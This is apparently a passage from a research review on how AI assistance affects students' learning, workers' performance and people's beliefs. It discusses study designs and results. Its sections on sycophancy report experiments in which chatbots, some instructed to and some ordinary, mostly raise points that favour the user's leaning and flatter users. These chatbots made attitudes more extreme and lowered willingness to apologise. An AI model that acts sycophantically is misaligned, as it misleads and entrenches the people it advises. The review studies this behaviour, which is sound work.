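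The random assignment gives a fairer but less certain comparison. Among people who had started above the median, those with the more informative AI placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute in the last phase, compared with 4.82 for those with no AI. Among people who had started below the median, the figures were 2.63 and 3.36. The gap between higher and lower starters was therefore 2.56 with the AI and 1.46 without it. Wu and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero but do not report a test of whether the gaps differed from each other. If both gaps are about equally uncertain, the difference of 1.10 between them has a margin of error of about 2, so it could easily be due to chance.

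In this experiment, weaker reasoners asked for the more informative AI on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger reasoners. If heavy use does hinder learning, this difference would widen the gap between the two groups, just as weak students' low use of a helpful tool does.

### Following the same students over time

Strömberg and colleagues had far more data, combining 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in one Chinese county with a June 2025 survey that asked when each student had started using AI. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a student's scores after starting with the change over the same months among students who never started. Comparing each student with their own earlier scores removes the effect of fixed differences between students. The method assumes that, without AI use, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount.

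Six months after students started using AI, homework scores were 18% higher and homework took 19 minutes less, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The drop in exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or about 0.7 using the more common standard deviation for a single subject.

Several checks support the comparison. Exam scores in the two groups had followed almost the same path before students started using AI, and family background differed little. A student might start using AI after becoming ill or losing interest, and do worse for that reason rather than because of AI, but Strömberg and colleagues found only five cases of such a large fall among students not using AI. Results were similar on exams identical across schools, so teachers' adjustments to their own tests can't explain the loss.

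However, one result is hard to explain. Students who said they had started using AI in October 2022 seemed to see their scores fall by about 25% within five months, more than later users did. But OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, and the Chinese chatbots that most students used came out even later. Some of these students probably misremembered the date. If so, their scores fell before they could have used AI for much of their homework, and the drop attributed to AI may have had another cause.

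The study also found larger losses among heavier users, from 5% for students who reported up to an hour a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. This pattern is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the average loss, because students chose their own hours and reported them at the end. Those who stopped caring about school may have both used AI more and studied less. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well on exams, but Strömberg and colleagues caution that this does not show that making the other AI users spend longer would restore their scores.

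Strömberg and colleagues used the reported hours to explain a gap of 3.2 percentage points between boys, who lost 21.6%, and girls, who lost 18.4%. For each sex, they multiplied the share of students at each level of use by the loss at that level and added the results, which gave 21.3% for boys and 18.6% for girls. On this calculation, heavier use by boys accounts for 2.7 of the 3.2 points. The arithmetic is the same as in the school example, but the result is only as reliable as the estimated losses at each level of use.

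The strongest third of students, judged by their exam scores in September 2022, lost 24%, while the weakest third lost 16%. The gap in exam scores narrowed because the strongest students lost more. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, the weaker people seemed to lose more.

### Comparing people by what they were offered

The most reliable remedy is an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone who was offered the AI with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. This preserves the random assignment, because a lazy or struggling person is equally likely to be in either group. In the school example, it gives the correct effects of the offer, 6 points for strong students and 2 for weak ones.

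Dropping people after a study starts can undo the random assignment. Tennessee students left remedial classes once their scores were high enough, so a program that worked would move the students it had helped most out of those classes. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept students in the analysis after they left. When they analyzed only students still in remedial classes, the program group's initial scores were 0.088 SD below the control group's, twice the difference in the full sample. The estimated effect hardly changed, but the bias could be much larger in a more successful program.

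*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) first compares students by when they got access to AI, then separately examines how exam scores varied with use. In a university course on mathematical proof, 75 students got early access to an AI support system and 78 got it later. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower, but the confidence interval ran from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher. Both comparisons include the 16 students with early access who never used the system.

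To estimate the effect on people who actually use the AI, researchers can divide the offer's effect on scores by its effect on use. In the school example, 6 / 0.6 and 2 / 0.2 both give 10, which correctly shows that strong and weak users benefit equally. This works only if the offer affects scores solely through use. Dividing also magnifies random error. If the effect of the offer has a standard error of 2 points in each group, the effect on users has a standard error of about 3 points among strong students and 10 among weak ones. The estimate for weak students also describes only those who took up the offer, who may differ from those who didn't.

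The estimated effect of using AI can depend on how "use" is defined. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students reached 12 hours, and Google and Fab AI estimate that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 SD. That is close to the overall effect of 0.258 SD divided by 0.69, a calculation that assumes students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. Their other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, implies only about 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

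Developers tend to prefer the larger figure from such a calculation. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation in the second year of their trial would raise scores by 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls this the number to "anchor on". The estimate is reasonable for students who stay in the program all year, but a district deciding whether to adopt the program should expect closer to 0.06 to 0.08 SD.

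### Randomising the help itself

Researchers can measure the effect of more help, or a different kind of help, by assigning it at random. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, divided 334 university students preparing for an exam into three groups. One had only a textbook, one could use an AI tutor after first reading alone, and one could use the tutor freely. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of requiring students to read first, which comparing students who chose to read first with those who didn't would not show.

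The same approach can test how people should use AI. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students chose whether to ask for explanations or have AI write text. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) instead randomised advice on how to use an assistant built for an econometrics course in Chile. About half of 289 students received emails encouraging them to ask for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions, and to check the answers. They scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam than the other students and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. The emails might have helped partly by reminding students to practise, with or without AI.

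### Randomising encouragement

Often researchers cannot stop the control group from using AI, because chatbots are free and everywhere. They can still encourage a random part of the sample to use one. The effect of use, among people whom the encouragement persuades, is then

effect of encouragement on the outcome / effect of encouragement on use

Gallegos had done this earlier in the same course. University rules required that every student have access to the assistant, so before the midterm he sent messages promoting it to a random third of 303 students. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but grades did not improve detectably.

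Gallegos concludes from the two experiments that gains come less from adopting the assistant than from guidance on using it. The first experiment is only weak evidence that adoption brings little gain. With 101 students encouraged to use the assistant and 202 not, the standard error of the effect of encouragement on grades is roughly 0.12 SD before any adjustment for students' backgrounds. Dividing by 0.11, the effect of encouragement on use, gives a standard error of about 1.1 SD for the effect of use on grades. Even if using the assistant raised grades by 0.5 SD, the encouraged group would have gained only about 0.06 SD on average, far too little to detect.

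This problem is worse when researchers compare kinds of user, because encouragement may persuade some groups and not others. Suppose messages raise use of the 10-point program from 60% to 80% among strong students but only from 20% to 25% among weak ones. The messages then raise the strong group's average by 2 points and the weak group's by half a point. Dividing the weak group's gain by its change in use, 0.05, multiplies the random error by 20. Researchers should test beforehand whether their encouragement moves the group that interests them most. Where emails have little effect, scheduled sessions with a teacher may work better, as they did in Sierra Leone.

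## Testing whether AI strengthens what people already believe

People ask AI about gun control, how to invest their savings and whether they owe a friend an apology, and answers to these questions can't simply be marked right or wrong. The main worry with such questions is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to favour the user's view. Users mention which way they are leaning, the AI gives mostly reasons for that side, and they treat those reasons as independent support. If this happens to people on both sides of a question, they end up further apart and more confident in their views.

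### Measuring whether people move apart

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a design that can detect this:

1. Describe a decision and ask which way each person is leaning, before anyone uses AI.
2. Randomly assign people to no AI, an ordinary AI, or an AI with instructions to be more sycophantic.
3. Have the people with AI discuss the decision with it, starting with a message that states their leaning.
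4. Record everyone's final choice.

*Divergence* is the average final choice of people who first leaned towards a high answer, minus the average final choice of those who first leaned towards a low one. The effect of AI is the divergence with AI minus the divergence without it. A positive effect means AI pushes the two groups apart, and a negative effect, called *convergence*, means it brings them together.

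In this invented example, people decide how much of $100 to give to charity, and half of them lean each way.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards a lot | $70 | $62 | $78 |
| Leaning towards a little | $30 | $38 | $22 |
| Average | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Divergence | $40 | $24 | $56 |
| Effect on divergence | | −$16 | +$16 |

The average gift is the same in all three columns, so the average effect of either AI is zero. The effect on divergence is a gap change with initial leaning as the moderator. If X is 1 for people who lean high, d in the regression equation used for careful reasoners estimates this effect.

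Studies of attitudes often measure *extremity* instead, which is the distance between an answer and the middle of the scale. This misses people who change sides. Someone who moves from 30 points in favour of a policy to 30 points against it is as extreme as before, but has made a large move towards the other group, which divergence does measure.

### Why the experiment needs a group without AI

Suppose researchers compare a sycophantic AI only with one that argues against the user, and people end up $40 apart with the first and $20 apart with the second. The sycophantic AI may have pushed people apart, or it may have had no effect while the other AI brought them together. If people without AI are also $40 apart, the second explanation is right.

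A study needs a group without AI because people's answers can change over the course of a conversation for reasons other than the AI. First answers contain some random error, so people who start with an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing happened in between. Thinking about a question for longer might also harden people's views. Both effects would also occur in the group without AI, so comparing how much each group's answers change removes them.

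### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even people who weigh evidence perfectly, if the AI chooses examples to fit the user's guess and the user doesn't know it.

In a hypothetical example, a bag contains either 80% red balls or 80% blue balls. After a first hint, everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that the bag is mostly red. When a chatbot asks for their guess, 60% of people say "mostly red" and 40% say "mostly blue". The chatbot then shows each person a ball from an imaginary bag of the kind they named, and each person believes it came from the real bag.

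By the rules of probability, seeing a red ball should raise a person's belief in "mostly red" from 60% to 86%, and seeing a blue one should lower it to 27%. People who guessed red see a red ball 80% of the time, so their belief rises to 74% on average. People who guessed blue see a red ball only 20% of the time, so their belief falls to 39% on average. The two groups began with the same belief and are now 35 percentage points apart. Since 60% of people guessed red and 40% guessed blue, the average belief over everyone is still 60% (0.6 × 74% + 0.4 × 39%).

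The average stays the same for any set of hypotheses. A rational user who sees example d updates their belief in hypothesis h to

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

where p(d) is how likely they thought the example was beforehand. The sycophantic AI draws its example from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the hypothesis the user named. If people name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, then across all users the examples turn up exactly as often as p(d) predicts, and average belief cannot move. Individual users, meanwhile, become more and more certain of whatever they guessed first. With balls from the real bag, they would all approach the truth.

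The argument depends on the user not knowing where the balls came from, because someone who knew would ignore them and stay at 60%. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a separate proof by Kartik Chandra's team at MIT that sycophancy can lead even a perfectly rational person to delusion.

### A number game with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it from 0 to 100, saw another sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. Batista and Griffiths randomly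 assigned each person to one of five chatbots, and the table shows four of them.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the fifth chatbot, which had instructions to praise the person's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

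The chatbot without instructions behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used the uninstructed chatbot grew slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. The large fall in confidence with random sequences was mostly appropriate, since most people's first guess was wrong and the new numbers showed that it was.

The evidence is strongest for the 23.6-percentage-point difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them could be due to chance (p = 0.143). Sequences that contradicted people's guesses may have helped less than random ones because they can suggest another narrow rule. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increasing by two" but fits "increasing by equal steps".

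More people dropped out in the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences. If those people also gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate with random sequences would fall to about 25%, which is still four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

A more serious limit is that everyone had a chatbot. In Wason's original version, people chose their own sequences and mostly tested ones that fitted their guess. People might therefore do just as badly alone as with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot experiment shows that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but not that using AI makes people worse at finding rules.

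### Thirty decisions with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions without AI. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults to each make ten decisions from a set of 30. Other economists had already used these tasks, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that favoured a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

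Each person made three or four decisions without AI, three or four after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and three or four after talking to a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Conversations lasted up to four minutes. Nearly everyone assigned to a conversation had one, so unequal use is hardly a problem.

To check whether the chatbots were sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices and used a language model to label which ones came up in 10,019 conversations. Human raters largely agreed with the model's labels on a sample. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely.

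| | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning high | −0.113 SD | −0.012 SD |
| Effect on people leaning low | +0.103 SD | +0.021 SD |
| Effect on divergence | −0.216 SD | −0.033 SD (not significant) |

Without AI, the two groups were about 1.03 SD apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this to about 0.81 SD, even though most of the points it raised supported the side people were already on. It moved the groups closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of divergence (p = 0.054).

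People's views converged significantly less with the more sycophantic chatbot than with ordinary AI (p < 0.001). The extra sycophancy roughly cancelled the convergence but did not reverse it. The 95% confidence interval for the sycophantic chatbot's effect on divergence runs from about −0.10 to +0.04 SD, which is consistent with at most a small divergence.

The 0.22 SD figure probably overstates the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and people who lean towards one can only move towards the other, so even random changes of mind would look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with how certain people were that an option was right, the estimate fell to 0.13 SD.

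Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people's views further apart. They had been told in the survey to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have encouraged that prediction.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This comparison covers only first replies, so it is weak evidence about conversations that go on for hours.

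### Convergence is not always better reasoning

Suppose the right answer to a question is 70. Half the participants lean high and answer 70, and the other half lean low and answer 30. After talking to an AI, the first group answers 60 and the second 40. Divergence has halved, but the average error is still 20 because the first group moved as far from the right answer as the second moved toward it. If the AI had persuaded everyone to answer 20, divergence would be zero and the average error would be 50.

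Good advice can make people's answers diverge when the right answer depends on their circumstances. Someone who needs their savings next year and someone who won't touch them for 30 years should probably invest differently, and an AI that moved both towards the same portfolio would serve at least one of them badly. If people's answers converge on a moral question, such as how much to give a stranger, they may have noticed considerations they had overlooked, or the AI may have nudged everyone towards the same conventional answer.

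On the seven tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann classify as having an objectively correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD (p < 0.05). This is evidence that it passed on useful information, and that people did not converge because it confused them, since confusion would have made their errors larger. But some people who had leaned the right way could still have become less accurate, even though accuracy improved on average. Studies should therefore report the change in error separately for people who started on the right side and those who started on the wrong side.

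The other 23 tasks have no such check. People became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but confidence is poor evidence that they had. Shaw and Nave's participants also grew more confident with an assistant that was wrong about half the time.

### Politics and personal quarrels

Experiments on political attitudes and personal conflicts give more reason for concern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot either had no special instructions, was told to validate their view, was told to question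 it, or talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the results.

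The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots present facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, too, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Sun and Wang (2025) also separated flattery from agreement, in an experiment with 224 people. Attitudes hardly changed, but an AI that adapted to the user's position without complimenting them gained trust. Instructing an AI to stop flattering users could therefore leave the more influential part of sycophancy in place.

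*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied how people judge their own conduct. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either them or the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

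People whose chatbot took their side in the real conflict rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. Neither was compared with having no AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the chatbots' instructions for discussing users' real conflicts. One chatbot was to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. The results imply that users rated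 themselves about 5.2 on average after talking to the first and 4.2 after talking to the second. If they would have given themselves 5.2 without any conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not change their ratings and the critical one made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. A control group that received no reply would avoid that problem.

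Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts either. Some participants may have been right to feel more justified, and others may have been wrong to apologise.

### Why the results differ

| | Compared with | Outcome | Ordinary AI | AI told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Chatbots that chose examples differently | Guesses about a number rule | Few found the rule, slightly more confidence | Much the same |
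| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Choices, most of them with real money at stake | Groups moved closer | No clear change |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Political attitudes | No effect | More extreme and certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical AI | Judgements of one's own conduct | Not tested | More sure of being right |

The studies disagree much less when they make the same comparison. In experiments that compared a more sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic or critical one, the more sycophantic AI usually left people surer of their views or further apart from each other. The two experiments that compared ordinary AI with no relevant conversation found no divergence. People's preferences also depend on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side than to the critical one, whereas Conlon and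 Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

The difference in tasks probably explains why explicit sycophancy pushed people apart on politics but not in the economic decisions. A chatbot can give people new facts about an unfamiliar investment problem, and those facts move both sides in the same direction. Most people have already heard the main arguments about abortion, and their position may be part of who they are. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on such questions.

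Beliefs and choices may also respond differently, because people can lose money on a bad investment but not by stating a more extreme opinion. With the more sycophantic instructions, people still converged after talking to GPT-4o but not after talking to the newer GPT-5.2, and the difference between the models was significant (p = 0.015).

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also learn to discount the slant. If someone expects 62% of an AI's points to support them whatever the truth is, they learn nothing about which side is right from a conversation with 62% support, but they can take 45% support as evidence against their view. Only an AI more sycophantic than they expect would mislead them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less (p = 0.02). But the other two comparisons by AI use were not significant, and a simple correction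 for three tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.017. Frequent users may also differ in other ways, such as being readier to take an AI's advice.

Other evidence suggests that people often don't notice the slant. Rathje and colleagues' participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Many noticed a difference in the replies but attributed it to their own prompts, so they had no reason to correct for the chatbot's slant. One concluded that a chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because their questions were not open-ended enough.

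### Whether it depends on how a person reasons

None of these experiments shows that AI strengthens existing beliefs more in one kind of reasoner than another. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people only by how they use AI. Cheng and colleagues measured demographics, personality, AI use, and attitudes towards AI, but not reasoning style. Because the effects remained after they controlled for these traits, they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But the effects could still be twice as large in some people as in others, even after such controls.

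Sycophancy did have a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, on people with positive attitudes to AI. But participants gave both ratings after reading the reply, and people may well see an adviser as objective because it has just praised them.

The closest result on reasoning style comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which an AI argued against participants' answers. People lower in need for cognition were easier to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. Need for cognition was the only one of ten traits whose association with persuasion survived a correction for multiple tests, and it did so clearly only for changes in confidence (p = 0.009). For how often the AI succeeded, the corrected p-value was 0.054.

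Being easy to persuade is different from being set in one's views. If people who dislike effortful thinking follow whatever an AI says, an AI that raises opposing points should bring them closer together than it brings others, and a very sycophantic AI should push them further apart. People prone to *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, would instead accept the points that support their views and dismiss the rest, so even an ordinary AI could push them apart. Enjoying thought does not protect against this, because a person can put a lot of thought into finding faults with unwelcome evidence.

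No published study seems to have randomised sycophancy and also measured reasoning style or motivated reasoning beforehand. The claim that AI strengthens the biases of a particular kind of person is therefore untested in this form. An experiment to test it could extend Conlon and Schwardmann's design as follows:

1. About a week before the main session, measure need for cognition, open-mindedness and motivated reasoning. For motivated reasoning, show each person two invented studies with equally good methods, one supporting their view on some issue and one opposing it, and ask how good each study is. The difference between the ratings is the score. The issues should not appear in the main session, or the score will partly reflect how strongly people feel about the questions there.
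2. In the main session, use both factual questions on which political groups disagree and questions of value. Record each person's leaning and confidence before they know whether they will have AI.
3. Randomly assign people to no AI, ordinary AI or more sycophantic AI. Give those without AI the same amount of time to think.
4. Check that the two AIs differ by counting the arguments they raise on each side. After the final answers, also ask people how sycophantic the AI seemed, using a validated questionnaire such as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026).
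5. Record final answers and confidence, and ask again a week later without AI.
6. Calculate AI's effect on divergence separately for people with high and low scores on each measure, then subtract one effect from the other.

Suppose ordinary AI increased divergence by 0.10 SD among people prone to motivated reasoning and reduced it by 0.30 SD among everyone else. With equal numbers of each, the overall effect would be a convergence of 0.10 SD, even though the half prone to motivated reasoning had moved apart. The result in step 6 would be 0.10 − (−0.30), or 0.40 SD. The factual questions would then show whether that half had also become less accurate.

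## Comparing weak and strong performers in real work

In a *field experiment*, researchers give AI to a randomly chosen part of a group and follow everyone in their ordinary work for weeks or months. Participants choose what to ask, and they can lose customers or money if they follow bad advice. A short laboratory task can't show whether people ask for help at sensible moments or act sensibly on the reply, and strong and weak workers may differ in both.

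When researchers study real work, they lose control over what the AI tells people. Shaw and Nave could choose which puzzles their assistant got wrong, but the AI adviser that Otis and colleagues gave to business owners in Kenya made thousands of suggestions, and nobody knows which ones suited which business. Results from real work are also noisy. The Kenyan owners' monthly profits averaged 19,550 shillings before the experiment, with a standard deviation of 23,420, so chance differences between firms can easily hide a modest effect of AI.

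### Early studies in which weaker workers gained most

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a business software company. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than random assignment, because managers might have started with teams that were already improving.

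With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, while less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported similar gains in their 2023 draft, of 14% overall and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers.

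In two other early experiments, most of the improvement from AI also came from lower-skilled people, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary. Noy and Zhang (2023) had people do professional writing tasks online, such as emails and press releases, with or without ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants GPT-4 for written tasks such as a 500-word memo to a chief executive, but also found that it could make their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities.

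Later work on similar tasks has mostly confirmed that weaker performers gain more from AI. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students used o1-preview, a more advanced OpenAI model. Students with lower grades improved most, and the quality of stronger students' work did not fall. It is less clear whether AI harms the best workers in ordinary jobs, though the small drop in quality among skilled support agents suggests it might.

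### A randomised test at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the customer-support study, but they assigned the assistant at random. It covered 5,940 Alibaba agents with less than a year in the job and lasted four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by only 0.042 points overall on a five-point scale, with ratings rising among the weakest agents and falling among the best. Customers came back with the same problem about as often as before.

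The estimated gain for the lowest-rated fifth of agents, 0.81 points, looks too large. Some agents get low ratings in one month through bad luck and do better in the next, with or without AI, so a fair estimate subtracts the improvement among low-rated agents who had no assistant. But the ratings of low-rated agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect. Unless the ratings of low-rated agents without it stayed flat, the analysis has probably counted some ordinary recovery as an effect of AI. The same problem could exaggerate the loss among the best agents.

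Better evidence of that loss comes from an outcome that Ni and colleagues did not use to sort the agents. In the highest-rated fifth of agents, the share of chats after which customers returned within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points (p < 0.05). The change was small, but it was the only statistically significant one among the five groups. Ni and colleagues suggest that the best agents used the assistant to handle more conversations at once. Using it made these agents about 9% slower to reply, and customers more often came back within ten minutes.

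### The Kenyan businesses

Otis and colleagues recruited small-business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. After three surveys, the researchers randomly gave 322 owners the adviser and 318 the business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. Four more surveys followed over about two months, and 97% of owners completed all of them.

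Otis and colleagues' main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit. They split owners into low and high performers at the median of this index before the experiment. They compared low performers who had AI with low performers who didn't, so ordinary recovery from a bad month should affect both groups equally.

| | Effect of AI | 95% confidence interval | p-value, corrected for several tests |
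|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| High performers | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gap change | +0.27 SD | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

The intervals come from the February 2024 draft and the corrected p-values from the later appendix. There is good evidence that AI affected the two groups differently, and fairly good evidence that it harmed the weaker one. The gain among high performers is less certain because revenue and profit vary more among successful firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's 2026 article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports the 15% gain without mentioning this uncertainty.

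Owners reported their own revenue and profit, so some of the difference could come from how they kept or remembered their accounts. The experiment also ended after two months, too soon to show whether owners who lost money at first by advertising or cutting prices to attract new customers would gain later.

### Why the weaker owners lost money

Otis and colleagues have given two explanations for why low performers did worse. In the February 2024 draft, they wrote that low performers sought help with harder problems. They later replaced this with the view that the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice. A program trained to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was a low or high performer did no better than chance. This is some evidence against the first explanation, but similar wording does not prove that the problems were equally hard. For example, "How do I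 get more customers?" may be easy to answer for a busy café and very hard for a failing shop.

The evidence for the second explanation comes from what owners wrote about recent changes to their businesses. Among low performers, 41% of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Access had no significant effect on how often high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, but it made them about 10 points more likely to mention the AI itself. They also described more unusual changes. Examples in the article for managers include a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

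The same advice to cut prices can suit one business and ruin another. Suppose two shops each sell 100 items a month at 100 shillings. One pays 80 shillings per item and the other pays 20. After a 10% price cut, the first shop earns 10 shillings per item instead of 20, so it has to sell twice as many to keep its profit. The second earns 70 instead of 80, so it needs to sell only about 15% more. An adviser that doesn't know a shop's costs can't tell which case applies, so the owner has to work out whether the advice fits.

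However, the appendix reports that 55% of high performers without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the roughly 53% of low performers with AI, which doesn't fit this account well. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business if successful owners used them so often. High performers may have timed them or carried them out better, but keyword counts can't show this. The analysis was also exploratory, unlike the comparison of revenue and profit, and Otis and colleagues had already changed their explanation once. Their data support the claim that weak owners took up more generic advice, but don't show that this advice caused the owners' losses.

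### A debating competition

One other experiment found that AI widened a gap, though the evidence is much weaker. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, held one-on-one debates on public policy for 142 Spanish undergraduates. After a first round without AI, a random half received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the later rounds, while the rest could use only ordinary internet sources. Judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored recordings of the debates out of 50.

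On average, ChatGPT raised scores by a statistically insignificant 0.15 SD. Students with merit scholarships scored 33.8 points with ChatGPT and 30.2 without it, a gain of 11.8%. Other students scored 31.0 with it and 30.5 without it, a gain of 1.5%.

The comparison rests on only about 21 scholarship holders, roughly nine of them with ChatGPT. Once Roldán-Monés controlled for students' backgrounds, the difference between the two gains was 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is not significant at the 5% level. The estimated gain for scholarship holders also evidently depends a great deal on the method of analysis. Five categories make up the total score, so ChatGPT's effects on them should add up to its effect on the total. For scholarship holders they add up to 6.6 points, but the main analysis implies a gain of about 3.6.

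Splitting the whole sample by first-round score gives a result in the same direction. The higher-scoring half gained about 2.4 points from ChatGPT, and the other half gained nothing. But a single five-minute performance is a rough measure of skill, and the ChatGPT group scored 1.5 points higher in that round (p = 0.08), before anyone could use AI.

### Experience is a poor substitute for skill

The support agents who gained most were both less skilled and less experienced, but Yu and colleagues (2024) found that experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI assistance. Employers therefore may not be able to rely on years in the job to decide who needs AI. An experienced worker may be better at spotting a wrong suggestion but has less to gain from a right one, and many people do a job for years without becoming much better at it.

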